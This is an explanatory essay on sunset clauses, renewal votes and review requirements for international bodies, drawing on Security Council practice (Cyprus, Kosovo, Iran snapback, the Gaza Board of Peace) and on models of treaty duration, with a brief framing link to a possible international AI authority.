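# Sunset clauses, mandate renewals and periodic review of international bodies

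## What sunset clauses, renewal votes and reviews are for

A sunset clause ends an international body, or one of its powers, on a set date unless members decide to extend it. The United Nations peacekeeping force in Cyprus has operated under such dates since 1964. In January 2026 the Security Council, the fifteen-state body that sends UN peacekeepers abroad, extended the force until 31 January 2027 by 13 votes to none, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining (United Nations, 2026). If the Council does nothing before that day, the force loses its authority to operate. The United Nations Charter, the treaty that founded the UN in 1945, contains no end date, so the UN itself will continue until its members decide to close it.

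States that create an international body therefore have to decide its powers, how long it will last, and what happens to it if they later disagree. The same is true of anyone designing an AI authority, meaning an international body with power to inspect, license, limit or stop the development of advanced AI.

### The basic terms

Diplomats use the word "mandate" loosely. The United Nations' *Mandate implementation review* (2025), a report by the Secretary-General, applies it to almost any request for action that the Charter or an intergovernmental organ addresses to UN staff, and on that definition the Secretariat's budget papers for 2026 cite nearly 4,000 sources of mandates. A narrower meaning is more useful for questions of duration:

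- A mandate is the decision that tells an international body what it may and must do, and sometimes for how long. The UN Mission in South Sudan got its original mandate from a Security Council resolution of July 2011, and its current one runs to 30 April 2027 under the United Nations' resolution 2820 (2026).
- A renewal vote is the decision by which members extend a mandate that would otherwise end, such as the Council's vote on Cyprus in January 2026.
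- A review clause requires a scheduled assessment of a body, whether or not the body would otherwise end. Every four years, for example, UN member states go over the work of the entire UN development system and issue new guidance. The system continues whatever they conclude.
- An open-ended mandate has no end date and continues until members decide to end it. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, has had one since 2019, after three decades of fixed terms.
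- The default rule is what happens to a body if members reach no decision. The force in Cyprus ends. The Financial Action Task Force continues.

A mandate can include an expiry date, a review requirement, both or neither. At the UN, over 85 per cent of active mandates contain no instructions on review or termination.

A body usually takes time to close after its mandate expires. Its staff have to leave, and someone has to take over its property, records and unfinished duties, a process known as wind-down. The Security Council extended its force in southern Lebanon for what it called a final time, to 31 December 2026, and allowed a further year for the troops to withdraw, the United Nations reported.

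In investment treaties, "sunset clause" has nearly the opposite meaning. It is a clause that keeps the treaty's protections in force after the treaty ends or a state leaves it. Under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, existing investments stay protected for twenty years after a state's withdrawal takes effect. Italy left in 2016, so investors who were already there can rely on the treaty until 2036. Lawyers also call this a survival clause, which is a clearer name.

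### Where the idea came from

The argument for expiry is older than any modern international organisation. In a letter to James Madison dated 6 September 1789, Thomas Jefferson started from the principle that the earth belongs to the living, so no generation may bind the next. Using the French naturalist Buffon's mortality tables, he calculated that half of the people aged 21 or over at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years, which he took as the length of a generation, and concluded that every constitution, law and public debt lapses after that time.

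Jefferson's arithmetic has aged badly, but his answer to an obvious objection still holds up. The objection is that laws need not lapse if each generation is free to repeal the ones it dislikes. Jefferson replied that "the power of repeal is not an equivalent", because the people cannot assemble, their representation is unequal, factions capture the public councils, and bribery corrupts them. A majority may therefore want a law gone and still fail to remove it. If the law lapses by itself, its supporters have to get it passed again. Most later cases for sunset clauses repeat this argument about the default rule in some form.

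Madison replied to Jefferson in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, dated 4 February 1790. He feared that if a government needed a positive act of society to continue past a set date, that act might one day not come, leaving the country in an interregnum. He expected each deadline to create factions, reduce the value of property as it approached, and set those who wanted to revive the old law against those who wanted to remodel it. He also applied Jefferson's own reasoning to renewal, arguing that the obstacles that make a bad law hard to repeal make a good law just as hard to re-enact. Madison preferred tacit assent, under which a law stands until people decide against it. He still thought expiry useful in particular cases, above all to limit the debts and burdens that one generation might leave to another.

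Neither man had a record of expiring institutions to look at. The Americans who revived the idea in the twentieth century had regulatory agencies in mind. William O. Douglas, as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the American stock markets, proposed to President Franklin Roosevelt that every agency should be abolished within ten years of its creation, because the industries it regulated would otherwise capture it. *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry 2002), written for the research service of the US Congress, includes Douglas's recollection that Roosevelt would roar with delight at this and do nothing. Douglas thought that an agency did its creative work in its first decade or not at all, and after that was likely to become "a prisoner of the bureaucracy" (Illinois Issues, *Sunset Laws*, 1977).

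The political scientist Theodore Lowi proposed a "tenure of statutes" act in his 1969 book *The End of Liberalism*. Common Cause, a public-interest group, took up the idea and named it "sunset". Decades later, Lowi complained that the reformers had kept the label but lost the purpose. They wanted smaller and more efficient government, whereas he wanted a deadline that would force legislators to rewrite vague statutes as clear law after ten years of use. The disagreement continues in debates on international bodies, where some members see an expiry date as a way to get rid of a body and others see it as a time to decide again what the body is for.

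Colorado enacted the first state sunset law in April 1976. Another 35 states followed within six years, according to Common Cause's *The Status of Sunset in the States* (1982). The US Senate voted 87 to 1 for a bill to review most federal programmes at least once a decade, but it never became law. By 1990, however, 12 of the 36 states had stopped using the procedure, as McMurtry reports. They complained that it was expensive and time-consuming, attracted heavy lobbying by interest groups, and seldom closed anything.

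Texas kept its sunset process, which is the best-known model. A Texas agency ceases to exist on its sunset date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, typically for twelve years, as the Sunset Advisory Commission explains in *What does "Sunset" mean?* The commission evaluates each agency before that date. According to its *Sunset in Texas* (2025), 134 entities are due for review over the next twelve years, and an abolished agency has up to a year to finish its business. Between 1978 and 2001 the process ended 44 agencies and merged 11 more. In 1993 legislators nearly abolished the commission itself.

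The states that reported being satisfied in a 1992 survey had mostly played down termination and used the deadline to get a thorough evaluation. McMurtry judges that the threat of termination gives the review its weight even when legislators seldom carry it out. That seems right for Texas, where a permanent staff evaluates agencies and the legislature must pass a bill for each one. It is less clear that the threat keeps its force where members renew a mandate year after year without an evaluation.

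### What makes a body accountable

Supporters of sunset clauses usually say that these clauses make a body accountable. In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, Grant and Keohane (2005) define accountability as some actors having the right to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met them, and to impose sanctions if they have not. Judging requires information about conduct. Grant and Keohane add that information and sanctions are necessary but not sufficient, because both sides must also accept the standards and who is entitled to judge.

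A review clause requires someone to examine what a body did and report on it, but a bad report has no consequences for the body by itself. Members who dislike the findings must still collect the votes to change anything. A sunset clause carries the heaviest sanction available, since the body ends unless members renew it, but it does not require anyone to assess the body's work. Members can extend a mandate in a few minutes without having read anything about it. The Secretary-General's mandate review describes this kind of "inertia", a tendency to renew by default even where the instructions for review are clear.

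Standards have to come from somewhere else, normally from the mandate itself, but the states that drafted it often did not write down what success would look like. The Security Council recently tried to add standards for its force in Abyei, an oil-producing territory that both Sudan and South Sudan claim. In November 2025 it extended the force for a year and for the first time tied the mission's future to concrete progress on security and political commitments, according to Radio Tamazuj's *UN extends peacekeeping mission in Abyei for another year* (2025). The United States, which drafted the text, called the benchmarks reasonable and common-sense. On paper this gives the Council all three elements, but the commitments are those of the two governments. The mission could therefore lose its mandate because of what others do, and the people it protects would suffer much of the harm.

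Grant and Keohane distinguish accountability from checks and balances. Accountability works after the fact, by exposing, judging and punishing what someone has done, although the prospect of a sanction may deter abuse beforehand. Checks and balances prevent an action by requiring several actors to agree to it first. The American president's veto is a check, and impeachment is an accountability mechanism. A renewal vote has elements of both, because members judge the period just ended and the body cannot continue without their consent.

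Their list of the seven accountability mechanisms in world politics has no separate entry for expiry. The nearest is supervision by states, as when the executive boards of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund restrain those institutions or their heads lose office. States can also withhold money. Members who are unhappy with a body can cut its budget, replace its director or narrow its powers without ending it. Anyone who argues for an expiry date needs some reason to think that these milder sanctions would be too weak, or that members could not agree on them.

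Grant and Keohane distinguish two models of accountability. Under the delegation model, a body answers to those who entrusted it with power, and under the participation model, it answers to those its decisions affect. Renewal votes follow the delegation model. The civilians who rely on peacekeepers in South Sudan have no say in whether the mission continues, except through whatever influence their government has at the UN. Within the delegation model, a body may be seen as an agent that should do what its principals want, or as a trustee with duties of its own. Grant and Keohane's example of a trustee is a judge, who sometimes has to resist the will of the people who appointed them. A renewal vote suits an agent well. It is more awkward for an inspectorate or an investigative panel, because the states that such a body reports on may be among those voting on whether to renew it.

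### How the Security Council votes

Most of the bodies with well-documented renewals answer to the Security Council, so its voting rules govern those renewals. The United Nations' *Voting System* sets out Article 27 of the Charter, under which a decision on a matter of substance needs nine votes in favour from the fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it by voting against. Extending or ending a mission is a matter of substance. Procedural decisions also need nine votes but cannot be vetoed, as Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* explains.

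An abstention by a permanent member does not block a decision, although the Charter refers to the permanent members' "concurring votes". Russia and China both abstained on the Abyei renewal, which passed with 12 votes. Resolution 2504 of January 2020, which renewed permission for aid convoys to cross into Syria, passed with four permanent members abstaining and only one in favour, according to the website that accompanies Sievers and Daws's handbook *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*. By abstaining, a permanent member can show that it dislikes a mission without taking responsibility for closing it.

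A draft can also fail without a veto. At the end of 2014, a text on a settlement between Israel and the Palestinians drew eight votes in favour, two against and five abstentions. The United States was one of the two against, but according to Sievers and Daws's website, its vote did not count as a veto because the draft had fewer than nine votes in favour. Seven members who decline to support a renewal can therefore stop it, even if all five permanent members want the mission to stay.

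A UN Security Council resolution needs nine votes and no veto, whether it extends a mission or closes one. If a mandate has an end date, the members who want the mission to stay must win that vote, rather than the members who want it to end.

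## What happens if members cannot agree: expiry or continuation

When the Security Council is divided, it may lack the votes either to extend a mission or to close it, and the default rule then determines whether the mission ends or continues. Because of the veto, the default rule also determines which permanent member can get its way alone. A permanent member that wants to close a mission with an end date only has to vote against renewal. If the mission has no end date, the same member needs eight other votes and no veto from the other four permanent members.

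States have used four arrangements for cases where members cannot agree. The first three rows of the table are based on the Council's voting rules, and the fourth covers the Board of Peace, a body outside the UN.

| Arrangement | If nobody acts | Who can end the body alone | Who can keep it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry unless renewed | It ends on the set date | Any permanent member, at the renewal vote | Nobody |
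| Continuation unless ended | It continues | Nobody | Any permanent member |
| Trigger termination | It continues | A named actor, on a stated ground | Any permanent member, until the named actor uses the trigger |
| Renewal by one person | It ends on the set date | That person | That person |

### Expiry unless renewed

Most UN peacekeeping missions, including those in Cyprus and Western Sahara, have mandates that end on a set date unless the Security Council extends them. Before each end date, one Council member drafts an extension and the others negotiate over it.

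Because one veto is enough to end a mission, a permanent member can demand concessions in return for not using it, such as a smaller force, a narrower task or a shorter term. In March 2026 the Council extended its political mission in Afghanistan only until 17 June, although it had usually granted a year (Security Council Report, *UN Security Council Resolutions*). Diplomats call a short extension a technical rollover if it leaves the mandate unchanged and gives negotiators more time. Mission leaders have reason to keep every permanent member content, because they will need its consent again. The American lawyer Galbraith, in *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (2015), counts this among the ways an end date influences a mission's work long before the date arrives.

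The Council has also put end dates on sanctions. In March 2001 it imposed sanctions on Liberia for one year and indicated that its decision on extending them would depend partly on whether Liberia had met its other demands. Galbraith doubts that such a standard binds anyone in practice. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions to lapse could veto the extension whatever Liberia had done.

Closing a mission before its mandate ends takes a new Security Council resolution, which any permanent member can veto. The length of the mandate therefore determines how long the last decision stays in force if the Council is divided.

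### Continuation unless ended

A Council resolution with no end date stays in force until the Council passes another to end it. In a 1993 article on the Council's legitimacy, the legal scholar David Caron called the result the "reverse veto", because one permanent member can keep a measure in force by blocking the vote to end it. Galbraith points out that this favours whichever member likes the existing measure best, especially if that member also controls how others carry it out.

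The standard example is the embargo on Iraq. In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council banned almost all trade with Iraq and set no end date. After the war, in Resolution 687 of April 1991, it promised to review part of the embargo every sixty days and said it would lift another part only once it agreed that Iraq had disarmed. Despite these reviews, any relaxation still needed a vote that the United States could veto. From 1996 Iraq could sell oil to pay for food and medicine. Otherwise, by Galbraith's account, the American reverse veto stopped the Council from easing the sanctions. The trade embargo ended in May 2003, after the United States and its allies had overthrown the Iraqi government.

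The same veto power protected the Council's other resolutions on the 1991 war from repeal. The United States cited those resolutions as part of its legal justification for invading Iraq in 2003. Other Council members rejected that interpretation but could not repeal the resolutions.

Caron proposed that the Council write a special voting rule into its resolutions, so that a large majority of members could end a measure and no permanent member could veto that decision. He thought this would make resolutions easier to pass and give more weight to the ten elected members. But the permanent members would have to vote for a clause that reduces their own power. The Council turned instead to time limits, and in 2002 the lawyer Lutz Oette subtitled his article on the Iraq embargo "The End of Unlimited Sanctions in the Recent Practice of the Security Council".

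The UN mission in Kosovo is the clearest case of a whole mission that no Council member can close alone. The UN Security Council placed the territory under UN administration in June 1999, after NATO's bombing campaign against Yugoslavia. Paragraph 19 of the Council's *Resolution 1244* (1999), adopted by 14 votes to none with one abstention, established the civil and military presences for twelve months, "to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise". The mission therefore continued when the twelve months ended in June 2000, so the time limit did not work as a sunset clause. The mission was still reporting to the Council under Resolution 1244 in April 2026 (United Nations, 2026).

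Kosovo declared independence in 2008, and the permanent members disagree about whether the UN mission still has a purpose. The United Nations reported that in 2025 the American representative called the mission "bloated" and called for its drawdown. In April 2026 the United States told the Council that the mission had reached "the end of the road", according to Global Issues' *Kosovo mission head warns 'mistrust' threatens post-election stability* (2026). The UK government's *We continue to call on Kosovo and Serbia to resolve outstanding disagreements* calls a strategic review "overdue". BISI's *UNMIK's Diminished Role* reports that Serbia, Russia and China insist that the mission must stay. Russia and China could veto a resolution to close the mission, so its critics have concentrated on a strategic review and on its budget, which a staffing review has recommended cutting by 8.6 per cent.

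If the Council had given the mission a yearly end date in 1999, the United States could by now have closed it by vetoing a renewal. But paragraph 19 also covers the NATO-led force in Kosovo, so Russia or China could have ended the Council's authorisation of that force in the same way at any yearly vote since 2000. The default rule members choose when they found a body applies to its supporters and opponents alike, and members may later move from one group to the other.

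A third case combines continuation with scheduled reviews. In Resolution 1966 of December 2010, the Council created a residual mechanism to finish the work of the criminal tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, including hearing the last appeals, protecting witnesses and supervising sentences. The Council gave the mechanism four years from July 2012, with a review before the end of that period and every two years afterwards. After each review, the mechanism continues for another two years unless the Council decides otherwise. Russia abstained when the Council created the mechanism and has repeatedly complained that its work is taking too long, but Russia cannot close it with a veto because it does not need a renewal vote.

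Even so, continuation does not protect every part of the mechanism. The Council must vote to appoint the mechanism's prosecutor, who serves a fixed term, so a permanent member that cannot close the mechanism could still try to leave it without a prosecutor. A body with an open-ended mandate may likewise depend on regular votes for its officers or its money, and those votes give hostile members some of the leverage they lose when the mandate continues by default.

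### Trigger termination

A trigger termination is a clause that lets a named actor end a measure on a stated ground, without a new collective decision. Galbraith coined the term for a device that the Council had hardly used before 2015, and breaks it down into three parts:

- The activator is whoever may use the trigger. It could be one state, two permanent members acting together, a majority of the Council, the Secretary-General or another international organisation.
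- The standard is what the activator must find before acting. It can range from complete discretion to a precise factual test.
- The delay is the time between the activator's decision and the end of the measure. It can be anything from zero to several years.

The early examples had narrow standards. In November 1995 the Council decided that its arms embargo on the states of the former Yugoslavia would end in stages after the Secretary-General reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed the Dayton peace agreement. In 1999 it imposed sanctions on the Taliban, who then controlled most of Afghanistan, and decided that the sanctions would end once the Secretary-General reported that the Taliban had handed over Osama bin Laden. In both cases the Secretary-General had only to confirm an event, so nobody gained much influence over the measure while it lasted.

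A trigger with a looser standard affects negotiations over a measure from the start. A permanent member that is unsure about an open-ended measure may veto it because another permanent member could later block its termination, which is known as a reverse veto. A sunset clause reduces that risk, but the member must wait until a fixed date. A trigger lets the member get out earlier if the measure goes badly, and the member can threaten to use it to influence how others carry out the measure. Supporters may accept the trigger to get the measure adopted.

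Galbraith expects few triggers to let a single state cancel a resolution. Governments that badly want a measure may prefer no resolution to one that a rival can cancel. A hesitant member may also prefer to share the blame for cancelling, or may trade the trigger for some other concession. Some triggers would also be dangerous. If a trigger ended an authorisation of force after sixty days, the countries doing the fighting might escalate to finish in time.

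The three parts can compensate for one another. Galbraith suggests that two designs might be about equally easy to activate. In one, the Secretary-General has wide discretion and the measure ends after a week. In the other, any two permanent members must find that a specific standard has been met, and the measure ends after two months. The first would probably look fairer to other states.

The Charter has no rule on how Council resolutions end, so lawyers disagree about whether the Council may let someone else end them. Danesh Sarooshi, who wrote a leading study of how the Council delegates its powers, argues that only the Council can decide that a threat to peace is over. Galbraith replies that ending an emergency measure is a smaller power than creating one, and that the Council already lets states decide how to use force on its behalf, which carries greater risks. On this view, a trigger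 is lawful if the choice of activator or the standard the activator must meet gives enough protection against arbitrary use, so a single state needs a stricter standard than the Secretary-General. The argument seems sound, but it leaves open who decides whether an activator has met the standard, which became the main problem when states used a trigger against Iran.

### Iran and the snapback of 2025

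Between 2006 and 2010 the Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, most of which imposed sanctions. In July 2015 Iran agreed to limit the programme in return for relief. The other parties were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The governments that most feared Iranian cheating could not be sure that the Council would vote for new sanctions later, since Russia or China might veto them. The negotiators therefore reversed the default, and the Council wrote the result into Resolution 2231. Galbraith sets out the procedure, which became known as snapback:

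1. The six resolutions lapse when the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, reports that Iran has taken certain agreed steps.
2. A state that takes part in the deal may then notify the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance of commitments".
3. The Council has thirty days in which to pass a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
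4. If it does not pass one, the six old resolutions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day.

The thirty-day vote is on continuing the relief, so a permanent member that has sent a notification can veto the only resolution that would stop the sanctions from returning. France, for example, could restore them against the wishes of all fourteen other Council members. Germany could also send a notification, but it has no veto, so it would need a permanent member to block the relief or enough other members to withhold their votes. The deal also had a dispute procedure that takes up to 35 days, so a state that followed every step would need at least 65 days.

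Resolution 2231 also had a sunset clause. The whole resolution would expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal formally took effect. If nobody had used snapback by then, the old sanctions could be restored only by an ordinary vote.

In 2015 Galbraith judged the trigger lawful, "though with little room to spare". A state needed only to believe in good faith that Iran was in serious breach. If it plainly did not, other states would have grounds to treat the sanctions relief as still in force and refuse to restore the sanctions. States have since disputed the trigger twice.

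The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. In August 2020 it nevertheless sent the Security Council a notification to restore UN sanctions, arguing that Resolution 2231 still listed it as a participant. Almost every other Council member replied that it could not do this after leaving the deal, and the Council took no action. The US government, with almost no support, maintained that the sanctions had returned. A new administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

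On 28 August 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their own notification. By then Iran's stock of enriched uranium was far above the limits in the deal. The three governments had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran resumed negotiations, let inspectors return and accounted for the uranium. On 19 September a draft to keep the sanctions lifted failed in the Council, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A week later a Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same count. On the European reading, the six resolutions came back into force at the end of 27 September.

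China, Iran and Russia reject that reading. They argue that the three European governments had broken their own commitments under the deal and had not properly used its dispute procedure, so their notification had no legal effect. On 18 October 2025 they declared that Resolution 2231 had expired. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States therefore hold that six sanctions resolutions bind every UN member, a claim that China, Iran and Russia deny. No court automatically hears such a dispute, and sanctions work only as far as states enforce them, so the trigger has restored the sanctions in Western practice but not everywhere.

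The objections in 2020 were about who was using the trigger, and those in 2025 were mainly about whether the Europeans had met the conditions for using it. A trigger removes the need for a new vote, but states that would have voted no can still dispute afterwards whether its conditions were met. The sunset clause also affected the timing. Galbraith had expected states to hesitate, because a state that uses a trigger alone bears the political consequences alone. The three European governments did hesitate for years while Iran exceeded the limits. They acted seven weeks before their power to use the trigger expired, when waiting much longer would have meant losing it.

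### Renewal by a single person

In November 2025 the UN Security Council endorsed an American plan to end the war in Gaza. The plan provided for a new Board of Peace, chaired by President Donald Trump, to run the territory's transitional administration. Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Russia abstained, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2803* (2025). Under the Council's *Resolution 2803* (2025), the Board and the international security force in Gaza "shall remain authorized until Dec. 31, 2027, subject to further action by the Council", and the Board must report every six months. The authorisation therefore expires at the end of 2027 unless the Council renews it. Any permanent member can veto a renewal, and the United States can veto any attempt to withdraw the authorisation sooner.

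The Board also has its own charter, with a different rule. Trump ratified the charter in Davos on 22 January 2026, as the White House announced in *President Trump Ratifies Board of Peace in Historic Ceremony* (2026). Just Security's *Expert Q&A on the Charter of the Board of Peace* (2026) notes that the announcement did not include the text. The known version is the one the United States sent to world leaders with their invitations, which Magid (2026) published in The Times of Israel as *Full text*.

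Under Article 10 of that version, the Board dissolves whenever the chairman considers it "necessary or appropriate". It also dissolves at the end of every odd-numbered year unless the chairman renews it by 21 November of that year. The first deadline is 21 November 2027. If the chairman does not renew the Board by then, it will end on 31 December 2027, the day the Council's authorisation runs out.

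Member states have no vote on renewal, and the rest of the charter closes most of the ways round this:

- They can make decisions by majority, but only with the chairman's approval.
- They cannot vote the chairman out. He leaves office only if he resigns or if the Executive Board unanimously finds him incapacitated. He selects the members of the Executive Board, can remove them and designates his own successor.
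- They can amend Article 10 only by a unanimous vote that the chairman then confirms.
- He is the final authority on what the charter means.

He also decides whether to renew each state's three-year membership, except for states that contribute more than $1 billion in the first year. An unhappy member can leave at once by written notice, or withhold its money, since all funding is voluntary. *Trump's Board of Peace*, a legal commentary in JURIST, compares the arrangement to a sole proprietorship.

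The renewal date in the charter therefore does very little to make the Board accountable. Accountability in Grant and Keohane's sense requires an outside judge, but here the person who runs the Board decides whether it should continue. Because one person decides, there is no disagreement to settle, and the default rule matters only if the chairman fails to act before the deadline. Trump's chairmanship is separate from his role as US representative and has no end date, so he could still hold the power of renewal after leaving the presidency.

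The Council's deadline is a real check on the Board only in Gaza. If the chairman renews the Board and the Council does not, the Board will survive as an organisation but lose the Council's authority in Gaza. According to Just Security, the Board could not authorise the deployment of forces elsewhere without similar Council action or the host state's consent. If the chairman dissolves the Board, the Council cannot keep it in existence by extending its authorisation. He has to decide forty days before the Council's deadline, so Council members may know his decision when they negotiate their own.

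### How much the default rule matters: two illustrations

Repeated renewal votes put a body at more risk than any single vote suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that members renew a body with probability r at each vote, and that the votes are independent. The chance that the body survives n votes is then rⁿ. If r is 0.95, the chance of surviving ten votes is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the body has about a 40 per cent chance of closing by the tenth vote.

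Even rare blocking would bring r down to 0.95. If each of the five permanent members independently blocked one renewal in a hundred, the chance that none of them blocked a given renewal would be 0.99⁵, or about 0.95.

Unlike in this model, the chance of renewal varies between real bodies. The force in Cyprus has been renewed more than sixty times since 1964. If each renewal had a probability of 0.95, the chance of that would be under 5 per cent, so the true probability must have been much closer to 1. Variation also raises the number of bodies that survive. If members always renew half of all bodies and renew the other half with probability 0.9, the average is still 0.95, but about 67 per cent survive ten votes, more than if every body had a 0.95 chance at each vote. Repeated votes most threaten bodies with at least one strong opponent.

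The second illustration compares expiry with continuation. It uses these quantities, for a single decision:

- g is the chance that the body still deserves to exist.
- V is the value of keeping a good body, and H is the harm of keeping a bad one.
- r_g and r_b are the chances that members would renew a good body and a bad body if each had an end date.
- t_g and t_b are the chances that members would vote to terminate a good body and a bad body if neither had an end date.

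Under expiry, members lose a good body if they fail to renew it and keep a bad one if they renew it, so the expected loss is g·V·(1 − r_g) + (1 − g)·H·r_b. Under continuation, they lose a good body if they terminate it and keep a bad one if they fail to, so the expected loss is g·V·t_g + (1 − g)·H·(1 − t_b). Expiry is the better rule when its expected loss is smaller, which rearranges to:

(1 − g)·H·[(1 − r_b) − t_b] > g·V·[(1 − r_g) − t_g]

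Each square bracket is the chance of deadlock, when members have too few votes either to renew the body or to terminate it. If they have enough votes to do one or the other, the result is the same under both rules. The inequality therefore compares the expected harm from bad bodies that members deadlock over with the expected value of good bodies that they deadlock over.

Take g = 0.8, r_g = 0.9, t_g = 0, r_b = 0.5 and t_b = 0.1. Members deadlock over a bad body 40 per cent of the time and over a good body 10 per cent of the time. The left side is 0.2 × H × 0.4 = 0.08H, and the right side is 0.8 × V × 0.1 = 0.08V. The two rules are equally good when H equals V, and expiry is better if a bad body would do more harm than a good one does good. Changing one number at a time moves this balance a long way:

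| Change from the base case | Expiry is better when |
|---|---|
| None | H is more than V |
| Members renew good bodies more reliably (r_g = 0.98) | H is more than 0.2V |
| Good bodies are more common (g = 0.95) | H is more than 4.75V |
| Members renew bad bodies more often (r_b = 0.8) | H is more than 4V |
| Members renew good and bad bodies alike (r_b = 0.9) | Never |

If members renew out of habit, as in the last row, an end date closes no more bad bodies than an ordinary vote to terminate would, and it still risks closing good ones.

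The same inequality applies to the disagreement between Jefferson and Madison. If Madison was right that good laws are as hard to re-enact as bad ones are to repeal, deadlock is equally likely over good and bad bodies, so the two brackets cancel and leave (1 − g)·H > g·V. If g is 0.8, expiry is the better rule only if a bad body does more than four times as much harm as a good one does good. Jefferson's case depends on deadlock being more common over bad laws than over good ones, for instance because the people who profit from a bad law work harder to protect it.

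Nobody has measured these probabilities for international bodies, and they would change if the default rule did. A government that would never propose closing a mission may still withhold its vote at renewal, or trade it for a concession. The inequality also assumes that members agree on which bodies are good. The permanent members disagree about whether the Kosovo mission is, and the default rule that the Council chose in 1999 has let the judgement of Russia and China prevail.

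## How long a term should last

Members who give a body an end date must also decide how long its term should last. The Security Council usually extends its missions for a year or less, while the states that negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it a first term of 25 years. A short term lets members correct a mistake soon after they notice it, but a long term lets them hire and build, rely on one another, and renegotiate less often. Most research on this trade-off concerns treaties, many of which create no international body, so its lessons for bodies are indirect.

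### What members learn during a term

States often cannot tell, when they sign an agreement, which of them will gain most from it. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, Barbara Koremenos (2001) models agreements that run for a limited time, after which members have seen how the gains fall and can renegotiate. A state that fears losing out can still sign, because a bad division will last only until the end of the term. The more uncertain the division of gains, the more states want a limited term and a renegotiation.

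Noise, her term for variation in outcomes that the agreement did not cause, has the opposite effect. A bad harvest while a trade pact is in force is one example. More noise makes it harder for members to see how the agreement itself is working, so they gain less from a chance to renegotiate.

A standard formula from statistics shows roughly how noise slows learning. Let r be the variance of the noise in one year divided by the variance of members' initial beliefs about the division of gains. If the noise is independent from year to year, and both the noise and the initial beliefs are normally distributed, members will have resolved a share n/(n + r) of their uncertainty after n years. With r = 1, they resolve two-thirds of it in two years and 91 per cent in ten. With r = 10, they resolve only a sixth in two years and half in ten. When there is a lot of noise, members who set a short term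 will renegotiate knowing little more than they did at the start. Three months, the length of the extension the Security Council gave its Afghanistan mission in March 2026, is hardly enough time to learn whether a mission works.

Koremenos argues that the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty faced the kind of uncertainty in her model and chose the solution it predicts. Her argument suits cases where the unknown is a fixed fact, since one trial period may then be enough for members to settle the matter for good. If conditions keep changing, what members learned in one term may be out of date in the next, so they have a reason to keep renegotiating.

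Learning can also end an agreement that was worth keeping. *Dynamics of Risky Agreements* (2025) models two parties to an agreement that favours only one of them, when neither knows which. Either can end the agreement by quitting. Both stay while the evidence is unclear, but as evidence accumulates, one party becomes convinced that it is the loser and leaves, even if the agreement leaves the two better off in total. In the model, every efficient agreement that comes into force eventually ends this way, and some never start. Under some conditions, the parties do better when the agreement reveals less about who is winning.

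In Koremenos's model, states can rewrite the terms, so the winner can compensate the loser and keep the agreement going, whereas in the 2025 model a disappointed party can only leave. A renewal vote can resemble either model. Frequent votes help members adjust if they may change a body's tasks and budget when they renew it, but if they can only accept or reject an unchanged mandate, frequent votes give whoever is losing more chances to close the body.

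### Uncertainty, risk aversion and the cost of renegotiating

In a second model, Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, treated a fixed term as insurance against events that members cannot foresee or control. She derived three predictions about when states will use one:

- They use fixed terms more when they are more uncertain about the future.
- They use fixed terms more when they are more risk-averse, meaning that they would accept a smaller gain in exchange for a more certain one.
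- They use fixed terms less when these cost more, chiefly because renegotiating takes time and money.

A simplified calculation shows why, and also gives an ideal length. Suppose that each renegotiation costs c, and that the division of gains drifts at random after each one, with a variance that grows by σ² a year. A member with risk aversion a loses (a/2)·σ²·t in the t-th year after a renegotiation. Over a term of T years its average yearly cost is

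c/T + a·σ²·T/4

The first part falls as the term gets longer, and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when T = 2√(c/(a·σ²)). If c is 4 and a·σ² is 1, the best term is four years. Quadrupling the variance shortens it to two years, and quadrupling the cost of renegotiating lengthens it to eight. Because of the square root, a moderate error in estimating any of these quantities does not change the best term much.

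Koremenos tested her predictions on a random sample of agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, where UN members register their treaties. *The Continent of International Law*, a working paper (Koremenos 2009), describes the method. She listed the agreements under selected headings in economics, the environment, human rights and security, ordered them with a random number generator, and checked each one against a set of rules. The rules excluded, for instance, agreements between one state and an international organisation, and agreements that only carry out the terms of another.

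At least two people coded the text of each agreement, answering more than 500 questions. They disagreed on about 4 per cent of the quantitative ones. A separate team judged what problem the states were trying to solve, so nobody who recorded an end date also judged the uncertainty that might explain it. The team rated uncertainty as high if shocks could substantially change who gained from the agreement, or if states had little idea how it would work in practice. It gave that rating to a 1974 agreement between Denmark and Sweden on pollution in the strait between them, because nobody knew how much waste was entering the water or how much the water could absorb.

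The 2005 test strongly supported all three predictions. By 2016, when Koremenos published *The Continent of International Law*, the sample covered 234 agreements. Most had an end date, including over 80 per cent of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones. These end dates were deliberate, since customary international law presumes that a treaty lasts indefinitely if it does not mention termination or withdrawal. In the 2009 version of the sample, which covered 145 agreements, the team rated uncertainty high in 80 per cent of economic agreements and 48 per cent of environmental ones, which fits the theory. They also rated it high in 68 per cent of security agreements and 43 per cent of human rights agreements.

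These percentages overstate how common fixed terms are in international cooperation. Koremenos counted an agreement once however often its members extended it, but counted a renegotiated agreement as a new one. States that replace a treaty every six years therefore add several fixed-term agreements to the pool, while a permanent treaty adds only one agreement. The coding of uncertainty also depends on judgement. Koremenos acknowledges that her team had to infer the problem states faced from the agreement and its background, because negotiators often left no record of what worried them.

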